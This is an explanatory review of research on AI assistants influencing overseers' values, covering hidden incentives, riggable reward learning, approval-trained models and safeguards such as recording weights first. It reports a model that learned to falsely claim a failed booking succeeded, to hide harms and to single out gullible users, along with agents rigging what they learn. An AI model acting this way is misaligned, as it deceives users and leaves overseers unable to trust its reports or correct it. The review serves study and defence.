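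Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behavior would improve a system's score, "revealed" if the system would learn that behavior given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the system does it. An assistant that has never steered its overseer's values may therefore still have an incentive to do so, and a change in its training could reveal that incentive.

They tested this with a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward at each step is:

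(1 if it cooperated last time) − (½ if it cooperates now) − ½

Cooperating lowers the current step's reward by half a point and raises the next step's by a full point. Always cooperating therefore earns 0 per step in the long run, and always defecting earns −½. But the researchers trained the learners to maximize only the current step's reward, which should have made them defect every time. A learner that cooperates gives up reward now to improve its own future conditions, like an assistant that uses part of one conversation to make the overseer easier to please in the next.

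Simple learners almost always defected, as intended. Many cooperated when the researchers added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had been cooperating tended to score higher, so the process kept and copied them without any learner having to plan ahead. A different algorithm with no such selection still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Rewarding an assistant for one conversation at a time therefore doesn't guarantee that its effects on later conversations will have no influence on training.

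A developer who tries ten versions of an assistant and keeps the two that overseers rate highest may select for steering without knowing it. If one version happens to shift how overseers weigh their values in a way that favors it, they may rate it higher, and the developer may keep it for that reason.

In a simulated news service, population-based training improved accuracy but also made readers' interests change faster and further. Recommendations changed readers' interests by design, so the simulation doesn't show how much real readers would change. But the extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weak systems may look safe because they can't yet exploit the incentive to change readers' interests.

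The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any influence it had. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game but didn't work well in the news simulation. An assistant would have to train on conversations with constantly changing overseers, which would make it harder to learn to help one person over several weeks.

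Krueger and colleagues also warn against overcorrecting by rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences fixed. They often prefer just removing the incentive to change those preferences, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments. An assistant rewarded for leaving the approver at 0.60 would have a reason to hide any evidence that might change the approver's mind.

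### Rigging what there is to learn

An assistant might also try to satisfy the overseer's values while still learning what they are. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines this situation in agents that learn a reward function, which scores how well things have gone, while trying to maximize it.

A learning process is "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, so that an agent's actions can reveal those facts but not change the answer. It is "unriggable" if the agent can't change the reward function it will learn on average. For a conversation about the approver's weight, this means that

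Σ P(h | π) × w(h) must be the same for every policy π

Here h is a complete conversation, w(h) is the weight the assistant learns from it, and π is the assistant's way of choosing questions. If questions about harms lead to a weight of 0.50 and questions about delays lead to 0.60, the process is riggable. The process would be uninfluenceable if the approver already had a weight and careful questions only uncovered it, but preference construction makes that unlikely.

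Armstrong and colleagues illustrate rigging with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the right goal turns out to be banking, but only 1 if it turns out to be medicine. The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, so the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either goal, the child still asks her and gets 9 instead of 1, even though asking the father would score higher under both goals (10 against 9 for banking, and 1 against 0 for medicine).

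An agent can also rig the process by not asking. In another test, both parents would have answered "doctor," but the agent stayed uncertain between the two goals as long as it asked neither. It went straight for the money, expecting a reward of 4.9, but earned −0.1 by the correct standard, whereas going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. An assistant that would do badly if the approver cared about breaches could similarly avoid the subject, leaving an uncertainty that benefits it.

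Making a process unriggable isn't enough, because the definition concerns averages. Suppose an approver is equally likely to have a weight of 0.50 or 0.60. An assistant that correctly identifies the weight will learn 0.55 on average, but so will one that uses a script to talk each kind of approver into the other's view, and it will get the weight wrong every time. In the paper's example, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a chess game and which side it should want to win. If the agent can arrange beforehand to want the other side to win, it will, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

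The remedy is to base the agent's goal on what would have happened without the agent. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximize the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent then gains nothing by changing the real message. Similarly, an assistant's target would be the weight the approver would have reached without the assistant.

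But that target rules out the benefit of value clarification. If the approver would have stayed at 0.60 without the assistant, the assistant would have to keep serving 0.60 even if its questions helped them see good reasons for 0.50. The developers would also have to define the counterfactual precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so developers may have to give up some of their ability to correct the process.

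### Preferences that change along the way

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops the assumption that a person has one reward function for an AI to learn. In its model, a person's cognitive state includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. The AI's actions can change both the world and the person's state. A way of acting influences the person if their reward functions develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence the person if every optimal way of pursuing it influences them.

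In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores doing nothing at 10 and seeing conspiracies at −100. Once he believes in them, he scores seeing more at 100 and doing nothing at −100. Suppose that the AI maximizes the sum of Bob's scores, each given according to his views at the time:

| Steps | Show conspiracies every time | Do nothing every time |
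|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |

An AI that looks three or more steps ahead therefore does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Shortening the horizon would help here but can cause other problems. For example, clickbait raises a reader's immediate interest but lowers their trust later, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

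The AI could also follow only one version of Bob's preferences. If it follows his initial ones, it leaves him alone when he starts as a skeptic, but when he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him that way and draws him back if he changes his mind. If it follows his final preferences, the AI gets more reward for influencing him even with a single step, since the converted Bob gives 100 and the unconverted Bob gives 10. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary training on human feedback to this last case, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. Liang and colleagues' hindsight method keeps the conversation out of the simulator, but it wouldn't stop an assistant from changing the values of the person who gives the rating.

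The numbers can't show whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would object to the influence on Bob but not to the influence on Diana, even though the two cases are mathematically identical.

One cautious rule permits only behavior that every reachable version of the person considers at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Suppose the approver would release A if the AI did nothing, and their weight could end up at either 0.50 or 0.60. Leading them to B would break the rule, because at 0.60 they still prefer A. Telling them about system D, the compromise between A and B, would be allowed, because they rate D equal to A at 0.60 and above A at 0.50.

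In Bob's case, the only behavior that passes is doing nothing. In the approver's case, the rule would block even an excellent argument for B, because without hearing it, the approver would still prefer A. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. They doubt that any formula can avoid judgments about which influence is acceptable. "Doing nothing" may also be hard to define for an assistant, because an overseer whose question goes unanswered might ask a colleague, who could also influence them.

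### What training on approval can teach

Williams and colleagues tested whether such incentives affect a language model's behavior. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model using positive and negative feedback from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim it had made the booking, or to cast doubt on whether the user should take the trip. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the bad consequences. Users who took the risk had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards.

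Leaving out the bad consequences gives a one-sided picture, like the assistant that asks only about past harms, but biased in the opposite direction. The model also learned to target such behavior. In simulated therapy conversations where only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, it learned to recognize those users and treat the rest normally. An overseer who tested such an assistant themselves might see nothing wrong.

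The users were simulated, and some were unusually easy to recognize because their descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Their results show that training on approval can produce targeted influence, but not how often this happens in commercial models. Two attempted remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety training improved the model's results on standard tests without greatly reducing the harmful behavior. Using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

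### Confirming the first answer

Training on approval can also produce the opposite failure, sycophancy. If the approver hastily answers 0.60 and the assistant calls it a sensible balance, the assistant hasn't changed the approver's values, but the approver never starts to reflect on them.

*Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing models for people's well-being, considers sycophancy a predictable result of rewarding affirmation, because a model can learn to confuse emotional support with agreement. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) describes comparisons of human and model responses to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Human commenters often point out what the person did wrong, while models of GPT-4's generation tend to be supportive and not mention it.

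Human feedback may be a weaker cause than this suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human ratings. In one, made by Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time; in the remaining cases, the two answers were equally agreeable. In a collection designed to represent diverse values, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

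Some cases are more worrying than the averages. When users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. In the diverse-values collection, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. A model that can recognize when agreement earns approval could learn to agree mainly in those situations, much as Williams and colleagues' model learned to single out susceptible users.

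Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model using AI judges with different scoring rubrics. Rubrics that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that suppressed them. The researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Still, an overseer who asks for a "supportive" assistant may get a more sycophantic one.

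The largest increase in inappropriate agreement came after training, from putting a profile of the user directly before their question, which raised it by 6.97 points across 14 models. Conversations that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when that person wasn't the user, while long impersonal text lowered it slightly. An assistant that remembers an overseer may ask more relevant questions, but it may also agree with the overseer more readily.

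These figures come from single replies to 3,298 invented messages, graded by a language model that agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time. The grading puts claims based on values in a separate category because nobody can verify them the way they can verify facts. That is sensible for a general test, but the test may not penalize an assistant for praising the weight an overseer hastily gave to a value.

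### When models yield and when they resist

Wang and Koch's experiments suggest that the same model can be sycophantic about one disagreement and stubborn about another. After the models answered the 78 dilemmas, the researchers showed them arguments for other points on the scale. The models' average answers moved 30 to 50% of the way towards positions at most two steps away, but only 7 to 24% of the way towards positions four or more steps away. In 157 trials at those longer distances, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the exact position argued for.

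Whether a model adopted a position also depended on whose view the researchers said it was. When told that a position it hadn't originally favored was its own earlier answer, GPT-4o adopted it 91% of the time. The rate was 44% when the position was said to be the user's and 17% when it was said to be another AI's. These gaps were much smaller in newer models. With GPT-5.4, the rates for its own supposed answer and another AI's differed by only 5 percentage points.

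Group pressure had less effect on more capable models. Each model discussed a dilemma with three copies of itself arguing from assigned positions. The five more capable models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, generally held their view when two of the three copies opposed it. When all three opposed it, these models gave way in 41.5% of trials, while the two less capable models gave way in 91.5%.

A model that resists more doesn't necessarily have better judgment. A distant view may be correct, and Wang and Koch point out that its distance isn't evidence against it, nor is the number of its supporters evidence for it. Their test measures the probabilities of numerical answers rather than behavior in open conversation. It also examines how people's views affect the model, not how the model affects people.

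If the same pattern holds in conversations about value weights, an assistant will concede most readily when its own view is close to the overseer's. Suppose the assistant leans towards a weight of 0.50 and the approver proposes 0.57. The assistant might accept the difference as minor, even though it changes the choice from B to A.

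## Where does help end and manipulation begin?

An assistant's role partly determines how far it may influence its overseer's values. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several roles, from an adviser that only applies its user's principles to a partner that challenges those principles.

### An adviser or a questioner

Giubilini and Savulescu (2018) make the most restrained proposal. Their artificial moral adviser takes the user's principles as instructions and supplies the facts and consistency needed to apply them to a particular case. If an approver told it to release the most useful system with a safety score of at least 65, it would pick B over A. Lang (2025) points out in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* that people have little reason to choose an adviser based on a particular moral theory, such as a utilitarian or Calvinist one, unless they already lean that way.

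The main objection is that the user's stated principles may need the most examination. In a passage Lang quotes, Giubilini and Savulescu imagine someone who asks for utilitarian advice, finds it too demanding and adopts a milder theory. The adviser has changed this person's principles just by applying them. An adviser that knows only the person's stated principles can't tell whether they found a real fault in the theory or just wanted an easier life.

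Lara and Deckers (2020) propose a Socratic assistant, which asks questions and leaves the user to find the answers. The best argument for it is that people who do their own reasoning keep control of the conclusion and get some practice. But Lang doubts that such an assistant could be completely open about values, because something has to determine which questions and objections it raises. An assistant that asks only about past breaches can move an approver from 0.60 to 0.50 without ever stating an opinion.

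### The anchoring problem

Lang prefers an assistant that reasons with its user and confronts them when their values, aspirations and conduct don't match. It would build one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to be, then give advice meant to narrow the gap. Suppose that a lapsed vegetarian who hopes to return to the diet asks whether to eat the meat a generous host has offered. The assistant reminds them of that hope, and they reply that they don't hold those values. Lang sees three possible explanations:

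- The assistant's model of them was wrong.
- Their values have really changed.
- They still hold the values but are denying it, because living up to them is hard or because they don't know themselves well.

An assistant that always defers to what the user says now will indulge excuses, but one that always holds them to what they said at the start will obstruct real changes of mind. Lang calls this the anchoring problem. An overseer could easily run into it. For example, an approver might write in January that they would never weight usefulness above 0.50, however busy the office became, then say 0.60 in June, when work is backed up and staff are complaining. They may have learned how delay harms people, or they may be giving way to pressure.

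Some cases are easy. A user who says they "never" held a value is probably correcting the model, while one who says they "no longer" hold it is reporting a change. For the harder cases, Lang borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard. Someone with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but enjoying one is compatible with enjoying the other, and deliberation can help them choose. The vegetarian's conflict is different because the pleasure of eating meat shouldn't count at all from the point of view they endorse, but it does count from the other. Lang would have the assistant support the endorsed view by default but let the user challenge it, since the other view may be the beginning of a new value.

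The assistant would then ask what the user used to believe, what has changed and whether they have met similar demands before. The more abrupt and unexplained the change, the more justification it would expect. If the evidence remained unclear, it would leave its models as they were and wait. The strongest argument for this approach is that it can catch a mismatch between someone's principles and their behavior while leaving the decision to the user. An adviser working only from stated principles would miss that mismatch.

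Lang recognizes the main objection, which is that the assistant may create the values it claims to find. People tend to give machines more authority than they deserve, so a user may accept a false claim about themselves and then change to fit it. He replies that no way of conveying ideas is free of influence, that advertisers and friends already influence us, and that an assistant can use the least intrusive methods by default.

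This reply is less reassuring for overseers than for the private users Lang has in mind, because the assistant may have a stake in the result. The assistant could demand a full explanation when the approver moves to 0.60 and accept a move to 0.40 without comment. Even an honest assistant favors the older value while it waits for better evidence. Lang also suggests that feeling one has betrayed one's integrity is a sign of weakness of will, but the assistant may have caused that feeling by having just reminded the approver of January's promise.

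### What counts as a value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that the problem starts with how AI systems represent values. A ranking of preferences records what someone chose but not why. The approver's 0.60 looks the same whether it comes from concern for people waiting for help or from a manager's deadline. A written principle such as "be helpful" isn't much better, because it leaves open how it applies in a new case. The paper proposes "thick models of value", structured representations that keep a value's justification and social meaning. An assistant with such a model might ask a user who wants "healthy living" what they care about, and learn that it is joy in physical activity rather than better test results.

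A method by Klingefjord and colleagues treats values as the things a person attends to when making a meaningful choice, excluding those that are only a means to something else. A language model interviewed Americans about questions such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one, because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they paid attention to whether she could talk to trusted mentors and connect the choice to her own faith. Participants then judged whether following one value rather than another in that situation would make a person wiser, and the researchers combined these judgments into a graph. Of the participants, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair.

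The best argument for this approach is that it explains how values can change legitimately without assuming that anyone knows the right values in advance. A new value improves on an old one if, from the person's own point of view, it corrects an error or omission. It can also resolve a conflict. Someone torn between honesty and tact may come to see both as parts of respect, which explains when each should give way. An approver might likewise replace "safety first" with "don't impose harms that people can't undo", and then find it easier to say which breaches matter most.

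But somebody has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues want to filter out slogans such as "Family Values", which may only signal membership of a political group, yet some people mean them sincerely. The interviewer that turned a biblical prohibition into a concern for mentors and conscience may have uncovered a deeper conviction or weakened a firm one. The 89% figure doesn't show which happened, since people may approve of a process even when it has changed them. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and leave open how to tell real moral assistance from subtle manipulation.

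### Losing the skill

Another worry is that an overseer who relies on an assistant for every hard judgment will get worse at making them. Losing a skill isn't always harmful. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS, and argues that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them or act on it. Weighing one outcome against another seems to be such a skill, and an overseer who has lost it also can't tell when the assistant's advice is bad.

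There is little direct evidence that this happens. The study found users who asked Claude to think in their place, but it looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether their judgment had declined or whether they had turned to Claude because they already felt unable to decide. The effect may also depend on who does the work. The Princeton students, for example, drew their argument maps themselves. Lang, following Callard, takes a similar view of aspiration, arguing that a mentor can support someone who is learning to value something but can't do the learning for them.

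Putting numbers on values can make them clearer, but it can also narrow what an overseer notices. Edelman and colleagues warn of "value collapse", in which people drift from the full range of what they care about towards thin objectives that are easy to optimize. An approver who has settled on a weight of 0.56 and two scores may stop asking or caring about anything the scores leave out, such as whether staff still understand the work the system does for them.

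### Deciding for other people

Lang's assistant tells a user what they would tell themselves if they were more like the person they want to be. That is a sensible aim for someone choosing a career, but an approver whose decision affects the public can't justify that decision by saying it brought them closer to their ideal self. On one view, tradeoffs made for other people need authorization from a human who has the right to make them and must answer for them.

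Officials who skip this step can be accused of values laundering, which means using a technical system to make a contested value judgment look like a finding. Suppose an agency asks an assistant how much weight to give usefulness, then announces that "the analysis supports 0.57". At that weight, System A wins. Nobody has said that the extra work is worth the extra breaches, and critics who object to that tradeoff have to dispute the 0.57.

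Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, analyses the conditions for holding officials to account, though without using the term. Outsiders need to understand the reasons, evidence, assumptions and tradeoffs behind a decision, and to know which official or institution is responsible for it. A decision can meet one of these conditions without the other. If a named director signs the agency's announcement, outsiders know who is responsible but still can't see why the weight was 0.57 and not 0.55, which would have favored B.

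The main objection to requiring human authorization is that it can be a mere formality, since people already sign off on analyses they don't understand. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens of the US Supreme Court, who said of a technical case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Human procedures can also hide a tradeoff. Revising one number in the American standard for fine-particle air pollution took regulators three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. Caputo hopes that AI could make such decisions easier to oversee by translating technical material and identifying the assumptions on which a conclusion depends. An assistant used this way would expose value judgments that might otherwise stay hidden.

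Caputo also proposes, for American administrative law, that agencies document the purpose, testing and versions of any AI system they use, and that some updates to a system count as amendments to the rule it applies. If an assistant suggested a value weight of 0.55 before an update and 0.57 afterwards, the agency would switch from B to A without anyone having decided to change the policy. Documentation alone wouldn't show that the weight was right, but it would give the public a chance to notice the change.

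### Four tests of influence

An overseer needs some way to tell legitimate influence from manipulation. Endorsing the change afterwards is not a reliable test, because successful manipulation also produces endorsement. In *Who's in Charge?*, most of the users who had come to believe AI-validated conspiracy theories expressed continued belief rather than regret. Users who had sent messages drafted by Claude sometimes regretted it and felt that the words weren't their own. Regret can therefore reveal an action that clashes with someone's values, but it is less likely when the values themselves have changed. The test can also reject good influence, since people sometimes resent being talked out of a comfortable opinion.

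A stricter test is whether the person would accept the process if they saw how it worked. An approver who learned that the assistant had asked four questions about breaches and none about delays might well object. But if those questions had already led them to give safety more weight, they may think breaches were the right thing to ask about, and they would be judging the process by the values it gave them. The disclosure may also be inaccurate, because a model's explanation of its behavior can differ from what produced it. And some good influence works before a person can appreciate it, as when a music student may not understand why a teacher insists on a certain piece until they have learned to hear what is in it.

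Legitimate influence should also work through reasons. Suppose the approver lowered their weight because breaches do irreversible harm. They are responding to a reason if they would raise it again after learning that staff can undo every breach. This test catches flattery, repetition and appeals to fear unrelated to the facts. It misses selective presentation of evidence, because a person can respond well to every true consideration they hear without ever hearing those on the other side. The test may also be too strict. Lang discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes it is wrong to help. If Huck's values were changing for the better, they were changing against the reasons he would have given.

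Finally, the person should remain free to revise the new value. An assistant fails this test if it hides earlier answers or wears the approver down whenever they reconsider. But even an approver who is free to revise the value will have no reason to if they never hear about the people who go without help. Acting on a value can also entrench it. *Who's in Charge?* points out that someone who acts on distorted values may end up in circumstances that reflect those values, and so find it harder to recover their own. After a year with system A, an office may depend on it so heavily that its approver can't easily imagine working without it.

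The assistant that asks only about breaches could pass all four tests if the approver judges the process afterwards. It would have more difficulty if they had to approve the method before the conversation. At that point, when they are still at 0.60, they would probably insist on questions about delays as well, and the assistant can't change a standard that someone has already written down. But an overseer can only consent in advance to what they can foresee, and Lang concedes that it may be hard to predict how a highly personalized assistant will behave or what effect it will have.

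### One and a half million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* examined how often ordinary conversations put people's judgment at risk. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. The researchers sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't authentically theirs, or act against their values. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

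The ratings measure potential. A doctor has the potential to disempower a patient, because the doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, but a good doctor doesn't use that power against the patient's interests. For value judgments, the four levels were roughly as follows:

| Rating | Use of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | It helps the user clarify their own values or offers several perspectives | Over ten messages, a user works out how to support a friend in an abusive relationship |
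| Mild | The user occasionally seeks its judgment, or keeps asking about something minor | A user asks eight times whether to buy a Honda or a Toyota |
| Moderate | The user regularly seeks moral verdicts, or gets one very confident verdict on a major decision | The AI tells a user that their parents are right and art leads to unemployment |
| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgment | A user asks about divorce, parenting, work and politics, and says they trust the AI's judgment more than their own |

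The method separates moral learning from distortion mainly by who does the reasoning. If the user explores the question, pushes back and reaches their own conclusion, the conversation counts as clarification even if their view changes. If the AI declares what is right and the user accepts it, the distortion rating rises with the stakes, the AI's confidence and how often this happens. When a user asks whether they should do something, the rater treats them as handing over a value judgment as well as a decision if reasonable people could disagree on purely moral grounds.

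Severe risks were rare. The most common severe risk, to factual beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe risks to value judgments were less common, appearing in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have between 10,000 and 100,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

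In the conversations with moderate or severe risks to value judgments, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions like "am I wrong?", and rarely pushed back. Claude most often judged other people's characters, for example by calling a partner toxic or manipulative. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risks of each kind received a larger share of positive ratings than average. They also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't say whether the models, the users or the people choosing to give ratings had changed.

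They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, and found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of the main sample and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgments. They warn against taking this as good news, because their method could detect a distorted value only if the user recognized it and said so in the same conversation, and people whose values have changed without their noticing won't do that.

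The classifier also has weaknesses. On 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales, its ratings matched one person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. On a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe", so the 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds. In another check, the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe for at least one of the three risks. The researchers advise against treating their rates as precise, and the rates may not apply to other companies' models.

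A more serious problem for overseers is that the scale can count steering as harmless. The assistant that asks only about breaches gives no verdicts, so its conversation with the approver would probably be rated as value clarification, the lowest rating. A Claude model also rated the conversations, which were with other Claude models, so it could easily have overlooked a moral leaning they all shared. The study is good evidence that some people hand their moral judgment to an assistant, but much weaker evidence of how often an assistant steers people who are trying to use their own judgment.

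### What developers tell their models

Developers often train models partly on data generated from published rules for how the models should behave. In the October 2025 version of its rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of the models' own agenda. It says steering can include psychological manipulation, concealing facts, selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic permits Claude to influence people through evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion, but not by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. Anthropic also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking, and says that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, that is a sign something has gone wrong.

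Both companies restrict the means of influence rather than its size, so an assistant could follow either set of rules and still move an approver from 0.60 to 0.50 with a good argument. OpenAI's rule comes closer to covering one-sided questions because it mentions omission, but a model that asks about breaches out of habit has no obvious agenda. Anthropic's disclosure test is a version of the one an overseer might apply, except that it relies on what the model itself would be comfortable revealing. A model that sincerely thinks breaches are the most important subject would therefore pass it.

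Published rules also don't show how a model behaves. *Who's in Charge?* found that Claude gave confident moral verdicts, but the paper's main sample dates from the month before Anthropic published the constitution, so it can't show whether the constitution changed this behavior.

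## What checks can an overseer apply, and what can they detect?

Experiments can show whether an assistant steers people, which published rules can't. Testers can measure an assistant's average effect on hundreds of people before any overseer uses it, and the overseer can then take further precautions. Researchers have tried some of these precautions, mostly on factual questions and political opinions. None of the experiments below measured value weights like the ones an approver sets.

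| Check, in order of use | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Test the assistant on a large sample | Hundreds of participants, again after each update | Standard experimental method |
| Record weights before any assistance | A few minutes on each of several days | Experiment on classroom decisions |
| Fix weights before seeing which option they favor | More abstract questions | Proposal only |
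| Warn the overseer about steering | Under a minute | Experiments with mixed results |
| Use separate assistants for facts and values | Two conversations, each with less context | Proposal only |
| Ask the questions in random order | A less natural conversation | Proposal only, as a safeguard |
| Hear assistants briefed from opposing sides | Roughly twice the reading | Experiments on factual questions and one moral dilemma |
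| Ask again without AI after two weeks | A delayed decision | Proposal only, as a safeguard |
| Have another person read the transcript | A colleague's time and some privacy | Proposal only |

### Testing the assistant before use

In the simplest test, people set a weight either alone or with the assistant, a random draw decides which, and the testers compare the two averages. The number of people they need depends on d, the shift they want to detect divided by the standard deviation of people's weights. By convention, testers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, which is called 80% power. These choices supply the 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula:

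people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting a shift of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 64 people per group, and detecting a shift of 0.2 takes about 394. Detecting the shift of about 0.4 that Rahman and colleagues found after conversations with ordinary chatbots would take about 100 per group. These figures include a small correction for having to estimate the standard deviation.

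Suppose approvers' weights have a standard deviation of 0.10. A shift of a fifth of that is only 0.02, but it would move an approver's weight from 0.55 to 0.57 and change the choice from B to A.

A panel of ten overseers is too small to reliably detect such a shift. With five people using the assistant and five working alone, the panel could reliably detect only a shift of about two standard deviations, or 0.20, and would have about an 11% chance of detecting half a standard deviation. Having all ten set weights before and after using the assistant would be more sensitive, but there would be no comparison group to show how much people's answers drift without it. The testing therefore has to be done on larger samples, before the panel starts work.

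Testers need fewer people if they record everyone's starting weight and adjust for it. If starting and final weights have a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². With r = 0.7, the required sample falls from 394 people per group to about 201.

They should also ask people to choose between systems, because a conversation can change what someone does without changing what they say they value. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between AI conversations' effects on attitudes and their effects on behavior. In one experiment, how much people felt they had learned correlated with attitude change (0.85) but not significantly with behavior. An assistant could similarly leave an approver's stated weight at 0.50 while making them more willing to release A.

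Even a large test has the same weakness as Li and colleagues' check on group averages, because opposite shifts in different people cancel out. The overseer needs other ways to look for changes in the weight they personally give to a value.

### Recording a weight first

Before opening the assistant, the approver writes down a weight, the reasons for it and how sure they are. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether the conversation changed anything.

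Overseers who make their own judgment before seeing the assistant's may also be less influenced by it. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three groups. They read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered, saw an AI-written recommendation, and then gave a final answer. Another saw the recommendation before answering, and a third had no AI. Half of the recommendations contained a deliberate error.

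When the recommendation was misleading, people who judged before seeing it chose the plan and reason that experts preferred 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw it first. They also copied the whole error less often (25.8% against 46.8%). When the recommendation was good, the two groups scored almost the same, 65.2% and 66.2%. The experiment was too small to rule out that judging first makes people slightly less willing to accept good advice.

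About two weeks later, the trainees judged new scenarios without AI. Those who had judged first scored 47.2% and the others 40.8%, but the difference could have been chance. The groups, of 68 and 64 people, were about the right size to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. The observed difference was 0.27 standard deviations, which would take about 220 people per group to detect.

People who record their own judgment before seeing an AI's can still be swayed by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates before seeing an AI's. A statistical model of their final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to their own figure and 0.44 to the AI's, and the AI's figure influenced them whether it improved the estimate or made it worse. If value weights worked the same way, an assistant that suggested 0.65 instead of 0.55 would raise the approver's final weight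 by about 0.04.

Overseers' confidence in their first answers is worth recording because less confident people seem to change their answers more. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined cases where people's first answers differed from an AI's. People adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident and 35.9% of the time when they had been most confident. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people, but Tamura and colleagues found a similar pattern with the trolley problem.

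Some ordinary conversations may not change people's choices. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) recruited 150 people for each of three groups to decide how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. One group discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, one with another person and one with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much people gave. Those who received advice had first stated a preference, which may have helped them stick to it.

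The record's main weakness is that the first weight may not be right. An approver may have invented it on the spot, so comparing later answers with it can show that the answers changed but not whether they got worse.

### Fixing the weight before seeing the winner

An approver who already likes system A may drift towards a weight of 0.60 once they know it makes A win. To prevent this, they can choose the weight before opening the sealed file that contains the systems' scores. Many of the researchers cited in this section similarly preregistered their studies, publishing their analysis plans before seeing the results.

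The questions must then use invented systems and a range wide enough to cover any plausible candidate, such as 50 to 100 on both scales. If the approver says that going from 50 to 100 on usefulness matters 1.1 times as much as going from 50 to 100 on safety, their weight on usefulness is 1.1 / 2.1 ≈ 0.52. They should also write down any minimum score for release, such as 65 for safety, because they could later choose a minimum that favors the system they prefer just as easily as they could choose a new weight.

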